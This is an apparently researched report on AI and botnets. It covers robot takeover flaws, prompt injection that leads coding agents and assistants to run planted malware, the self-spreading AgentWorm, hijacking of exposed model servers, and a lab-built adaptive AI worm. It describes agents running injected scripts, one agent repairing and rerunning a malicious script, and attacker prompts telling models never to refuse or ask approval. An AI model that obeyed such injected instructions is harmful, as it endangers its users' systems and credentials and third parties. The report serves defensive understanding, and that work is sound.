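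The effect of the March 2026 operation is uncertain. Attacks above 1 Tbps fell from 805 in the second quarter of 2026 to 251 in the third, and The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) calls the March operation the likely reason. But Cloudflare's figures show that such attacks had risen more than six-fold in the second quarter, directly after the operation. The July action against NetNut, which attackers had used to infect devices with variants of Mirai, fits the timing better, but nobody has shown what caused the drop. Smaller attacks became more common over the same months.

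### Paid relays

All five botnets in the table could relay traffic for other people. Some companies that sell this service, known as a "residential proxy", openly pay people to share their home internet connections. Others depend on devices whose owners never agreed.

The customers include serious attackers. In one week of June 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw 316 distinct groups, including criminals and spies, using addresses it suspected belonged to NetNut. In January, it had counted more than 550 groups on a rival network, IPIDEA, according to SC Media. Krebs on Security reports that the services also carry advertising fraud and mass copying of web pages for AI projects.

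Relaying gives a botnet operator a reason to stay quiet, because a device earns money only while its owner keeps it plugged in. Newer malware can both relay traffic and flood targets. Poireault (2026) reports in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* that Evooo1Bot uses Mirai's flooding code and also turns devices into lasting relays.

### Did any of these devices run AI?

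Investigators sorted the infected devices by product type, not by whether they ran AI, so nobody knows how many did. Routers, video recorders and picture frames don't need AI. Some security cameras recognise people or vehicles, and some television boxes take voice commands, often by sending the recording to a remote server. Attackers got into all of these devices through weak passwords, old flaws or malware installed at the factory, none of which depends on AI.

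The same investigations also found malware in a few products closer to what people imagine when they worry about hacked AI. BadBox 2.0 infected aftermarket car infotainment systems, which play music or show maps, but this is not evidence that anyone could steer or brake a car. XCPE's malware also turned up in digital signs and in telehealth devices, which connect patients to medical staff. Cloudflare, Google and HUMAN Security do not include home voice assistants among the device types they name.

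### Robots

On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a way to take over robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. It affects the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Laboratories, universities and some police departments use these models.

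Owners connect a new robot to Wi-Fi by sending it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. NIST's *CVE-2025-60250* (2025) records that the robots all encrypt these messages with the same built-in key. Anyone who extracts the key from one robot can send setup messages to any other robot nearby. The robots also fail to check the messages properly, so an attacker can hide a command in the network details and gain full control. *CVE-2025-35027*, from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates this second flaw 7.3 out of 10, which is high but not critical.

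The researchers said an infected robot could look for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and infect them "without user intervention", which would make the malware a worm. The takeover is well supported, because they published the code for it. The flaw makes spread from robot to robot plausible, but this remains the researchers' prediction, and no outbreak is on record. The worm would also spread much more slowly than Mirai, because it would need another Unitree robot within Bluetooth range, as in a laboratory with several of them or at a trade fair.

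In the summer of 2025, Unitree told the researchers that fixing the flaws would require full revisions of its systems and take quarters or years, and by early September it had stopped replying, according to BeyondMachines. After the flaws became public, the company acknowledged them on 29 September and said that most of the fixes were complete and updates would follow soon, Particle News reported. In the meantime, owners could protect their robots by switching off Bluetooth and keeping them on a separate network.

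Two of the same researchers and a colleague from the company Alias Robotics then studied what a compromised robot could do. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) ran an AI agent for security work on a G1. The agent moved from gathering information to preparing an attack on Unitree's own cloud servers. The test took place in a laboratory and the researchers don't describe a completed break-in, but it shows that a humanoid robot can serve as a base for attacks on other computers.

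They also found that the G1 sent sensor and status data to two outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. This is a serious privacy problem but not evidence of a botnet, because the robot's normal software sent the data and no intruder was controlling the robot. Despite all these problems, they called the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that the others they had seen are no better protected.

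Later work found more flaws. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) found weaknesses in every layer of the Go2, from its sensors to the ports for adding equipment. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) compared six makes of four-legged robot and found large differences in security. Many in the field treat Boston Dynamics' Spot as the benchmark. In October 2025, INCIBE's emergency response team disclosed significant flaws in a robot that military forces use for perimeter security and reconnaissance. Another model had no published flaws, but it had no independent audit either, so its clean record may only mean that nobody has looked.

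### What AI adds to a device

AI devices may warrant more concern because they tend to have stronger processors, more sensors, a constant connection and sometimes motors. Some of these features are much more valuable to a botnet operator than others.

A constant connection adds almost nothing to a device's value to a botnet, because every router already has one. A stronger processor helps more, as the agent on the G1 shows, but a cheap television box can already relay traffic or flood a website. It also runs Android, so an operator can install whatever program a paying customer wants. A general-purpose operating system was therefore more useful to the botnets of 2025 and 2026 than any AI feature would have been.

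A robot's sensors are more useful to spies than to people who sell bandwidth from hijacked devices. A home robot carries cameras and microphones from room to room, and the Go2's normal control channel sends live video and accepts movement commands. An intruder with full control of the robot could move it around a building and watch through its camera.

The biggest change is that robots can move, so a compromised one could injure someone or damage property, which a router cannot do. This has little appeal for an ordinary botnet operator, because a robot that starts walking by itself will probably be switched off within minutes, while a television box can relay traffic for years without its owner noticing. An attacker who wants to harm a particular person or organisation is more likely to exploit a robot's movement, and needs only one robot.

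## How can an AI agent be led to install malware by what it reads?

An attacker can get malware onto someone's computer by writing instructions where that person's AI agent will read them. The instructions may be in a web page, an email, a bug report or the notes that come with software. If the agent can run commands and follows the instructions, the attacker needs neither a password nor a flaw in the computer's software.

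### From text to infection

When a developer asks an agent to download and set up a program, the agent fetches the files and gives the setup notes to its model. The model receives the notes in one long text that also contains the developer's request, the agent's standing rules and the results of earlier steps. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm* that every part of this text can influence what the model writes next, regardless of who wrote that part. The model does not reliably distinguish a sentence in a downloaded file from a request by its user.

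If the notes contain an instruction to run a certain script, the model may write the command for it, and the agent then runs that command with the developer's permissions. Some agents ask for the user's approval first. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that became popular in January 2026, by default runs whatever commands its model writes, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Prompt injection means placing text in an AI system's input so that the system follows an attacker's instructions. Promptware is input written to make an AI application behave like malware. Most earlier demonstrations sent such text to a chosen victim, such as in an email or a calendar invitation. Spira and colleagues instead studied attacks in which the attacker publishes the text and waits for agents to fetch it, which can reach many strangers at once.

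A successful injection does not always install malware. If the injected text makes an agent send one private file to the attacker, the attack may end with the conversation. An agent that is tricked into downloading and running a program installs ordinary malware, which can keep running even after the owner deletes the agent. An agent can also save the attacker's instructions in its own settings or memory, and it will then read them again in every later session, even though the machine contains no malicious program.

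Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that these cases can leave identical traces in an agent's logs but need different repairs. Removing a malicious program achieves little if the agent's settings still contain an instruction to install it.

### Names that models invent

People usually ask for a software project by name, but its address on GitHub also includes the account that owns it. An agent told to "clone" a project (copy its files to the user's computer) has to fill in the owner's account name. Models that don't know the name often make one up. An attacker can learn which names they tend to invent, register accounts under those names and put malicious files in them.

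Spira and colleagues first measured how often models name the wrong owner for a project. They asked six models, 100 times each, for the command to clone each of 15 projects. The models named the wrong owner in 0.9% of answers for five projects from 2013 to 2018, and in 92.4% for ten popular projects from 2025. The researchers think the newer projects were missing from the models' training data.

Many of the wrong answers are useless to an attacker because the account they name already belongs to someone else. But in 27% of the answers about new projects, the account did not exist, so anyone could have registered it. Often the model had repeated the project's name as the owner's name, which an attacker can guess without testing any model.

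An agent that searches the web first usually gets a project's address right. In one set of tests on the coding tool Cursor CLI, 93.4% of addresses were right when the agent had searched, and 99.1% were wrong when it had not. Whether it searched depended on the model and the wording of the request, in ways users can hardly be expected to know. When told to clone a project called librepods, Gemini 3 Flash searched 95% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. When asked to print a command for cloning it, Gemini searched 10% of the time and Claude 80%.

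To test a complete attack, the researchers registered the wrong address that models most often gave for the librepods project. Their version of the project included a script that looked like a setup check but collected files containing passwords and keys and sent them to the researchers' server. The project's notes led the reader to run the script and did not mention AI. The researchers ran 20 trials per coding tool, using fake passwords.

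| Coding tool | Model | Fetched the planted project | Ran the planted script | Share of 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 | 4 | 20% |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 5 | 25% |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 | 6 | 30% |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 | 7 | 35% |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 | 9 | 45% |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 | 13 | 65% |

Cursor, for example, fetched the planted project in 7 of 20 trials and ran the script in 5 of those 7, so the attack succeeded in 25% of trials. The tools failed at different steps. Windsurf fetched the planted project every time, while Copilot Chat usually avoided the project but ran the script each time it fetched it.

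Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat read the planted notes only after the user asked a further question, such as how to run the project. Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read them unprompted. In one case, an agent fixed an error in a planted script and kept rerunning it until it worked.

Personal assistants made a similar mistake with add-ons. OpenClaw and two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, can install add-ons called "skills" from a marketplace named ClawHub. When asked to install a popular skill called Skill Vetter, OpenClaw tended to drop the word "skill" and look for "vetter", a name nobody had registered. In 40 trials with four models, it never chose the right skill, and it chose the unregistered name 38 times. Across 14 skills, 127 of 140 requests led to names an attacker could have registered.

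The researchers then tested what the assistants did with a malicious skill, which was kept on the researchers' own machine. One version gave a remote computer control of the command line, which in a real attack would make the machine a bot. They ran 10 trials of each stage, choosing the wrong skill and running its hidden code, and multiplied the two success rates to get overall rates of 40% to 100%. The lowest rate came from OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 Codex. It chose the wrong skill every time but ran the hidden code in only 4 of 10 trials, because it was the only model that read the skill's scripts in full first, and it sometimes refused to run them.

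These percentages describe what happens after a user asks for a project or skill whose invented name the attacker already controls. Nobody knows how often that occurs, so the percentages are not infection rates. The researchers also never uploaded malicious files to GitHub or ClawHub, so the platforms' malware scanners were not tested. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, but they may have the same trouble with any project that appeared after their training.

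When Spira and colleagues reported the problem, most of the companies said it was not their responsibility. GitHub attributed it to the behaviour of models and agents. Anthropic said it concerned model output in other companies' products. OpenClaw said the user had chosen to install the skill, although the user had asked for a different one. But ClawHub said it was considering reserving the names that assistants are likely to invent.

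### OpenClaw on personal computers

OpenClaw connects a language model to its owner's files, command line, email and messaging accounts. The owner controls it through a web browser panel that, by default, accepts connections only from the same machine. As with Ollama, many owners opened the panel to the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) found 21,639 exposed panels on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most required an access token, so a stranger could see the panel but not use it.

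Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* later reported more than 30,000 exposed installations between 27 January and 8 February. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company SecurityScorecard found panels at 28,663 addresses and judged 12,812 installations vulnerable to remote code execution. The vulnerable installations matter more to a botnet operator, although they have not necessarily been compromised.

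It is unclear whether exposure then rose or fell, because the two available comparisons disagree and neither uses the same method at both dates. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) compared 63,070 installations in Censys data on 31 March with a later SecurityScorecard figure of 135,000 for February, which would mean exposure had halved. But Censys' figures nearly tripled between January and March. The January search looked for panels under the project's two earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, so it may have missed some.

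Keeping the panel off the internet does not stop every attack. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw in which OpenClaw took the address of its control server from a web link and connected to it without asking for confirmation. An attacker who obtained the access token this way could take over the assistant and run code on the owner's machine. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites an Oasis Security report that a malicious web page could hijack a locally running assistant while its owner browsed. The browser attack on Ray also bypassed this protection.

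Attackers can exploit flaws like these without fooling the model. Such ordinary weaknesses dominate the published reports on OpenClaw. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) attributes 35.3% of reported weaknesses to access control, such as missing logins or excessive permissions, and 16.7% to injection of all kinds. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, of which only 11 concerned the text the model reads.

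That figure of 11 probably understates the danger. OpenClaw told Spira and colleagues that it does not treat prompt injection alone as a vulnerability, so attacks that rely only on it may never appear in an advisory.

### Malicious add-ons

The best evidence that criminals target the users of AI agents comes from ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on it and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, 824 of them malicious, according to Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026). The malicious share fell from about 12% to 8%, but the number of malicious skills more than doubled. Koi counted listings, so its figures don't show how many people installed the malicious skills.

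Most of these skills offered something attractive, such as a cryptocurrency tracker or a tool for summarising videos. Their instructions required another program to be installed first, and that program was malware. On Apple computers it was usually Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and private files.

This trick works on people as well as on agents. The instructions that Koi reproduces tell the reader to open a page and paste its contents into a command window, which a trusting owner might do by hand. An infection from ClawHub therefore doesn't prove that anyone fooled a model. Two other skills needed no such step because code that otherwise worked as advertised contained a hidden backdoor, which opened a command line to the attacker whenever someone used the skill.

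After these findings, ClawHub began to scan skills for malware. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reviewed the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. Two installed password stealers by the same method as the earlier campaign. Another contained a file padded with 22 megabytes of filler to evade scanners, many of which skip large files. ClawHub deleted all five when Unit 42 reported them.

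The remaining two skills made money without installing malware. One told the agent to fetch a list of financial products from the author's website before answering any question about money, and to recommend those products using links that earned the author a commission. The author could edit the list to change the advice of every agent that had the skill.

The other skill instructed agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to inflate the price of a new coin. Unit 42 calls this botnet activity, which is a reasonable comparison because one operator used a text file to direct many people's agents together. Unit 42 does not report how many agents took part or whether their owners knew what they had agreed to.

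### The altered Cline release

A case from February 2026 shows what an attacker might achieve with a single sentence. In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an AI coding tool with more than 5 million installations, set up an agent running Anthropic's model Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub. The agent had access to a command line, and the title of every report went directly into its prompt, so anyone with a GitHub account could write instructions for it.

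The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed this and tried it on a copy of the project, where the agent ran the planted code in every test. The agent had few permissions, but *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) explains that the agent shared temporary storage with the system that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could fill that storage until GitHub deleted the legitimate files, then replace them with altered ones. The publishing system would load the altered files that night and reveal the keys for releasing new versions of Cline.

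Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026, wrote several more times without an answer, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and replaced its keys, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the key that was still valid to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was that it also installed OpenClaw, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026).

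The altered version was available for about eight hours. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. The number of affected computers may be lower, because one machine can download a package more than once. Cline's code editor extensions, a separate product, were not affected.

Cline calls the addition benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, while Likhith calls it dangerous to install in secret because it can run commands, read stored passwords and restart after a reboot. Likhith is right about what OpenClaw can do, but a copy is only a bot if an outsider controls it, and neither account describes that happening. The same key would have let the intruder publish real malware.

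Nobody has established how the intruder got the key. Khan found signs that someone tampered with the shared storage between 31 January and 3 February, and considers the bug-report agent the most obvious way in, but says this is unclear. The prompt injection flaw has been demonstrated, and it is a likely but unproven cause of the altered release.

### Instructions that copy themselves

A self-copying prompt is text that makes an agent pass the same text on to other agents, so it spreads like a worm. It uses the models its victims already have, unlike a worm that carries its own model.

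Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented an early example, called Morris II, in 2025. It spread between AI email assistants when they forwarded its malicious text in their own messages, and it could send spam or leak private data. Zhang and colleagues note that the test used simplified assistants. The attack also gained no lasting control over them, and it stopped once an assistant no longer consulted the poisoned email.

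Zhang and colleagues built AgentWorm, which spreads between agents running unmodified copies of OpenClaw. An infected agent sends another agent a message that looks like a routine setup request. If the second agent complies, it writes the attacker's instructions into a settings file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. From then on, the agent carries out the attacker's task whenever it restarts and adds the worm's text to its messages in shared chats.

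In one version, the task was to fetch new instructions from a web address. This gives the attacker a command and control channel, so the agent behaves like a bot even though the "malware" is a few lines of English in a settings file. The attacker can change the instructions at any time without reinfecting the agent.

The researchers ran several OpenClaw agents on one computer, connected by a simulated chat service. They tested five models, three ways of delivering the worm and three tasks, with 50 trials of each combination, or 2,250 in total. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the instructions, carried them out after a restart and then included the worm in a reply. This happened in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5.

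Delivery through a malicious skill succeeded most often, at 82%, compared with 55% for a direct message and 51% for a web page. The infected agent could make three attempts, each with up to eight exchanges, and these retries raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

A separate test measured whether the worm could pass along a chain of agents, using 90 chains of up to five steps each. The worm travelled 4.8 steps on average when delivered by skill and 4.1 when delivered by web page, because every agent in the chain received an identical file. It averaged 3.0 steps by direct message, because each model reworded the instructions slightly and a firm order gradually became a vague suggestion.

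Zhang and colleagues also estimated how an outbreak might develop among 40,000 agents. They assumed that each agent contacts five others per round. At the worm's 84% success rate, each infected agent would infect 4.2 others per round, and nearly the whole population would have the worm within seven or eight rounds. The simulated outbreak died out when each agent contacted only one other per round and owners cleaned up half of the infected agents each time. The researchers expect slower spread in practice, because people might notice the strange requests and other messages would compete for an agent's attention.

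Adding written warnings to the agent's settings reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to between 37% and 55%, depending on how specific the warnings were. The 65% baseline covers only four of the five models because these tests left one out. The warnings had limited effect because the worm's instructions ended up in the same trusted files, and models often followed the worm's more detailed steps.

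Restricting which commands an agent could run blocked all three of the attacker's tasks but barely slowed the worm's spread. OpenClaw can edit its settings file without using the command line, so 75% of agents still saved the worm and 70% still passed it on. Such an agent does no visible harm, so its owner is less likely to notice that it is infecting others.

Only a sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which OpenClaw can run all its actions, stopped the worm completely. The sandbox discards any changes when the session ends. The worm could not reach the real settings file, so it could not reload or spread. This protection does not depend on how well a model recognises an attack, although a flaw in the sandbox could still let a worm out.

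OpenClaw includes this sandbox but turns it off by default. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 readable configuration files that users had published on GitHub and found that none turned it on, while 51 required a login for the control panel. A login keeps strangers out of the panel, but it doesn't protect against malicious messages that the agent reads after its owner has logged in.

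## Can attackers use an AI system without installing anything on it?

An attacker who can send requests to someone else's AI model can use it without breaking into the machine or installing malware. This is called model hijacking, or LLMjacking, and the owner pays for the usage. The first hijackers mostly wanted access they could resell. In 2026, several security companies recorded people trying to use hijacked models to attack other computers, but none of these recordings shows a successful attack on an outsider.

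### How a hijack works

The simplest target is an open model server. Chat programs and agents let users set the address of the model they use, so a hijacker can enter the address of the victim's server. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes three operators who did this with the company's decoy servers in March 2026. Hijackers typically send a short greeting to check that the server answers before sending their real request.

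A gateway such as LiteLLM is more valuable to attackers than Ollama because it gives access to paid accounts, and it is also easier to leave open. By default, LiteLLM accepts connections from any network, and it accepts any key unless the owner has set a master key. Many owners keep a well-known placeholder as their key, and Zenity Labs has seen attackers try it.

Attackers can also use a stolen key to a paid account. The security company Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking for this in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who broke into a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a tool for building websites, and took the cloud keys they found. Their script could check keys against ten AI services. In at least one case, they tested a key by sending a deliberately invalid request. The type of error showed whether the key had access to the model, without the model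 generating any text.

In both kinds of hijack, the attacker's software runs outside the hijacked system. The model servers in Zenity's cases keep no memory between requests, so an agent has to send its instructions, the conversation so far and its list of tools with each request. The model returns the next step, such as scanning a certain address, and the agent's software carries it out. The target of the scan therefore sees the address of the attacker's machine or a relay, and cannot tell whose model generated the step.

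### What the owner sees

A malware scanner looks for malicious files and programs. It has nothing to find during a hijack, because the attacker only sends text to the model server that the owner installed. Wiping the machine would not help either if the owner then set up the server again with the same open connection.

On the owner's own hardware, the main symptom of this misuse is extra load. Sysdig's *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) says that an owner would see "elevated compute and an open port". As with cryptojacking, this is easy to miss on a busy server.

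An unusually high bill is a sign that an attacker is using a company's paid account. Brucato calculated that an attack could cost up to $46,080 a day if the attacker used the full quota for Anthropic's Claude 2 in four cloud regions, at 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per minute in each and an average of 1.6 cents per thousand tokens. This is a calculated maximum based on 2024 prices and quotas, not an observed bill. An attacker who uses up the quota also locks out the company's own programs, which someone may notice well before the invoice arrives.

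The clearest evidence that attackers try to do this comes from requests sent to a decoy server. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* (2026) describes how an investigator made a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, look like a powerful AI server by giving it 500 stored answers. Shodan found it within three hours, and probing began an hour later. Over the next month it received more than 113,000 requests, 23% of which were attempts to find AI systems to use or exploit. The final week included 175 attempts to use the model.

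Visitors asked the decoy to write an erotic novel, extract information from technical documentation for a microprocessor, and organise social media posts about new software flaws. One tried to use the decoy to reach Anthropic's models. Nobody tried to run code on the machine. This surprised Kaspersky's editors, who suspect gaps in the logging. The Ollure decoys, though, recorded a few attempts to run code.

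An owner who read requests like these would know at once that a stranger was using the server, but often nobody stores the requests. Amazon's model service did not store prompts unless the customer turned that on, and the attackers Brucato studied checked this setting. Brucato also found traces of a program for sharing model accounts, which refuses to use any Amazon key with prompt storage turned on. Clark points out that someone who doesn't know a server is exposed is unlikely to be watching its logs.

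### The resale market

The account-sharing program was a "reverse proxy", which sits in front of a pool of accounts and passes each customer's request to one of them. Customers never see the keys, so a seller can keep charging them for access. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported a tenfold rise in hijackers' requests during July 2024. At that stage, Sysdig mentioned the use of hijacked models as weapons only as a potential harm.

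In 2024, people selling access to AI models relied on stolen keys. By the end of 2025, they were also looking for open servers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a supply chain that Pillar Security observed between December 2025 and January 2026. Bots scanned the internet for open model servers. Two to eight hours later, on average, machines linked to a website called silver.inc tested those servers by trying placeholder keys and checking which models were available and how well they answered. The website then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40 to 60%. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

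Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days, which Cohen and Fogel attribute to multiple groups in their full report. The total is therefore too high for silver.inc alone, although it has been linked to that operation, including in the questions and answers on Pillar's own page. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a campaign that Cohen and Fogel consider separate, which was looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. The sessions also include searching and testing, so their number doesn't show how many hijacked servers silver.inc had for sale.

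There is better evidence that customers' requests do end up on strangers' servers. In August 2026, SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reported that someone had added a decoy model server to a service offering "free" models. The decoy received a real programmer's coding session, including its history, the contents of folders and a list of the tools on that person's computer. A malicious server owner could have read all this and replied with instructions for the programmer's agent to follow. People who use suspiciously cheap or free models are therefore also at risk from whoever controls the server.

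### From resale to attacks

The three operators Zenity described wanted to use the models to run hacking tools, but only one named a real target. On 20 March 2026, this operator sent a decoy Ollama server a 140,000-character prompt containing the instructions for Strix, an AI agent that tests systems for security weaknesses. The prompt told the model never to ask for permission, to work through at least 2,000 steps, and to target a well-established French auction site. Repeated commands to try again suggest that a person was directing the agent. Zenity says it blocked the attempt.

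The other two cases are weaker evidence of an attack. One operator connected a set of 150 hacking tools called HexStrike AI but gave it no target. The other connected OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with instructions to analyse websites' code and never refuse, and then sent only test messages such as "hello". This person also leaked a GitHub username in the requests, which a careful professional would be unlikely to do. Strix and HexStrike can both be used in authorised security tests, but an authorised tester would have little reason to run either on a stranger's server.

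Three months later, Sysdig watched someone build an attack tool on a hijacked model. Starting on 12 June 2026, the operator used an exposed Ollama server for about eight and a half hours, and came back two days later for another six and a half. The tool divided an attack into stages, such as identifying the software on a target, matching it to known flaws, writing code to exploit them and searching captured files for passwords. The operator added stages during the first session and kept rewriting old ones.

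The tool's design suggests that the operator did not fully trust the model. In one version, the model could only propose ways in, and a separate program checked whether any had worked. The instructions also told the model to treat everything captured from a target as data and never as orders, which is a defence against prompt injection. Clark lists seven models that the tool requested by name, including commercial ones that an Ollama server cannot provide. The operator had apparently written the tool for paid services and then switched to a server that someone else was paying for.

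Every target was on a private network, so this case was not an attack on third parties, though some coverage presents it as one. The operator set up practice websites with invented names and later used addresses typical of HackTheBox, a training service for security testers. Clark says the intention is unclear and could be legitimate, though using the server without permission was still illegal.

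In October 2026, the security company Symantec published the most ambitious decoy design so far. The decoy had logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most of these were searches for models, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for configuration files. The requests included the complete working prompt of an attack agent, which its operators had sent because they believed a real model would answer.

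The prompt came with about 74 tools for scanning the internet, exploiting common website software, copying databases and controlling a botnet. It told the model to keep finding and infecting targets and installing cryptocurrency miners for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. To discourage refusals, it described reading passwords and keys as ordinary development work, cast the model as the operator's devoted companion, and described refusal as betrayal. A day later, a request from another address asked the model to decode a script that would install a miner, apparently on camera servers.

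The decoy did not run any of the tools, so the finding shows only what the operators built and what they wanted it to do. The 100,000 steps are a limit they set, and no model is known to have reached it. Symantec's researchers found no new technique in what the operators built. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports their view that the combination is dangerous because a less skilled person can give the model a goal and leave it to work. Using a stranger's model also gives the operators anonymity and removes the risk that a provider will ban their account.

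Defenders have difficulty observing both the planning and the break-in of the same attack, because a decoy model server records only the planning and the victim can observe only the break-in. In May 2026, for example, Sysdig documented an AI agent that got into an organisation's internal database in four moves, but Sysdig could not observe the model because it was running elsewhere. The model may have been hijacked, rented or the attacker's own.

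AI-assisted attacks are increasing overall. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked" rise across sectors (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The agency dates the rise to September. It attributes attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers fit the market that Pillar described. But anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer without hijacking anything, and the NCSC does not say in its statement how many attacks relied on each.

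### Is a hijacked model server a bot?

Zenity Labs compares the risk to botnets, "but this time with LLMs". A hijacked server doesn't meet the usual definition of a bot because it has no malware on it. That definition may be out of date, so it also helps to compare what an attacker can do with a hijacked server and with a conventional bot.

An attacker has much less control over a hijacked model server than over a camera infected with Mirai. Mirai's operators ran their own program on every camera and could order it to flood a website, but someone who hijacks a model server can only request output from the model. No request can make the server mine cryptocurrency or send attack traffic unless its owner has connected tools that can run commands. If strangers can use those tools, a hijacker may be able to install ordinary malware. That makes the campaign looking for MCP servers more worrying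 than silver.inc, even though the MCP campaign attracted less attention.

It is less clear whether this kind of hijack counts as persistent. The hijacker leaves nothing on the system between requests, and the owner can end the hijack in minutes by closing the port or replacing the key. Until then, other measures, such as restarting the server, generally don't end it. Restarting a camera, by contrast, removed Mirai, at least until the next infection.

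The third test is whether one operator directs many machines together. The Zenity and Sysdig cases fail it because each operator was using a single server. A reseller's pool comes much closer, because one program routes each request to one of many hijacked accounts or servers, but the requests come from unrelated customers with unrelated aims. The pool resembles a residential proxy network, except that the seller has no software on the machines.

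In an attack like the one Symantec captured, the hijacked model's role would be closer to that of the person running a botnet than to that of a bot, which receives orders and carries them out. The model would work out the orders, and the attacker's tools would carry them out against other machines, some of which would then become bots in the ordinary sense.

So a single hijacked server is not a bot, and estimates of botnet size should not include exposed model servers. "Botnet-like" is a fair description of a reseller's pool of hijacked servers. The distinction matters to an owner mainly because the remedies differ. A hijacker can keep using the server through the open port after any malware is removed, and closing the port does not stop malware that is already running.

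Attackers can easily use a server's AI model without permission and install malware on the same server. Agile Brand Guide's *Zenity Labs Reveals How Attackers are Weaponizing Enterprise AI Infrastructure*, a republished announcement, describes a LiteLLM flaw that allows remote code execution. Zenity's decoys recorded hundreds of attempts to exploit it on the day the fix came out. An attacker could have installed malware that day on a gateway that someone else was already using to generate text for free.

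## Could malware that runs its own AI model spread without human help?

Malware that runs its own AI model has already spread without human help in a laboratory. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes a worm that ran on a freely downloadable language model and copied itself to about 20 of 33 machines in a week. All 33 machines were deliberately vulnerable, and none had active defences. On the internet, such a worm would have to find vulnerable machines among well-protected ones and take over enough graphics processors to keep its model running.

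### Fixed and adaptive worms

A traditional worm carries a fixed set of methods for breaking in. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017, relied on a flaw that had been patched months earlier, so it could not break into computers that had the patch installed.

An adaptive worm works out how to attack each machine. In the version that Guan and colleagues built, a language model reads the results of a scan, identifies a possible weakness, writes code to exploit it and tries something else if that fails. No single patch stops such a worm, because a machine with one flaw fixed may have another. But the experiment covered only published flaws and common mistakes, such as default passwords. Ordinary patching and careful configuration would have fixed these, although an owner would have to fix every weakness instead of just the one a particular worm is known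 to use.

The self-copying prompts that spread between OpenClaw agents can only spread to victims who already run an agent. The adaptive worm brings its own model and can break into a camera or an office server that has no AI on it.

### The experiment on 33 machines

The researchers used an unmodified model published in 2025, small enough to run on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Small models tend to repeat failed attempts and make mistakes in code, so the researchers wrote a program that splits an attack into stages, records earlier attempts and gives the model reference material when needed. When the worm breaks into a machine with a suitable processor, it is designed to install the model there. Copies on weaker machines send their queries to a copy on a machine that can run the model.

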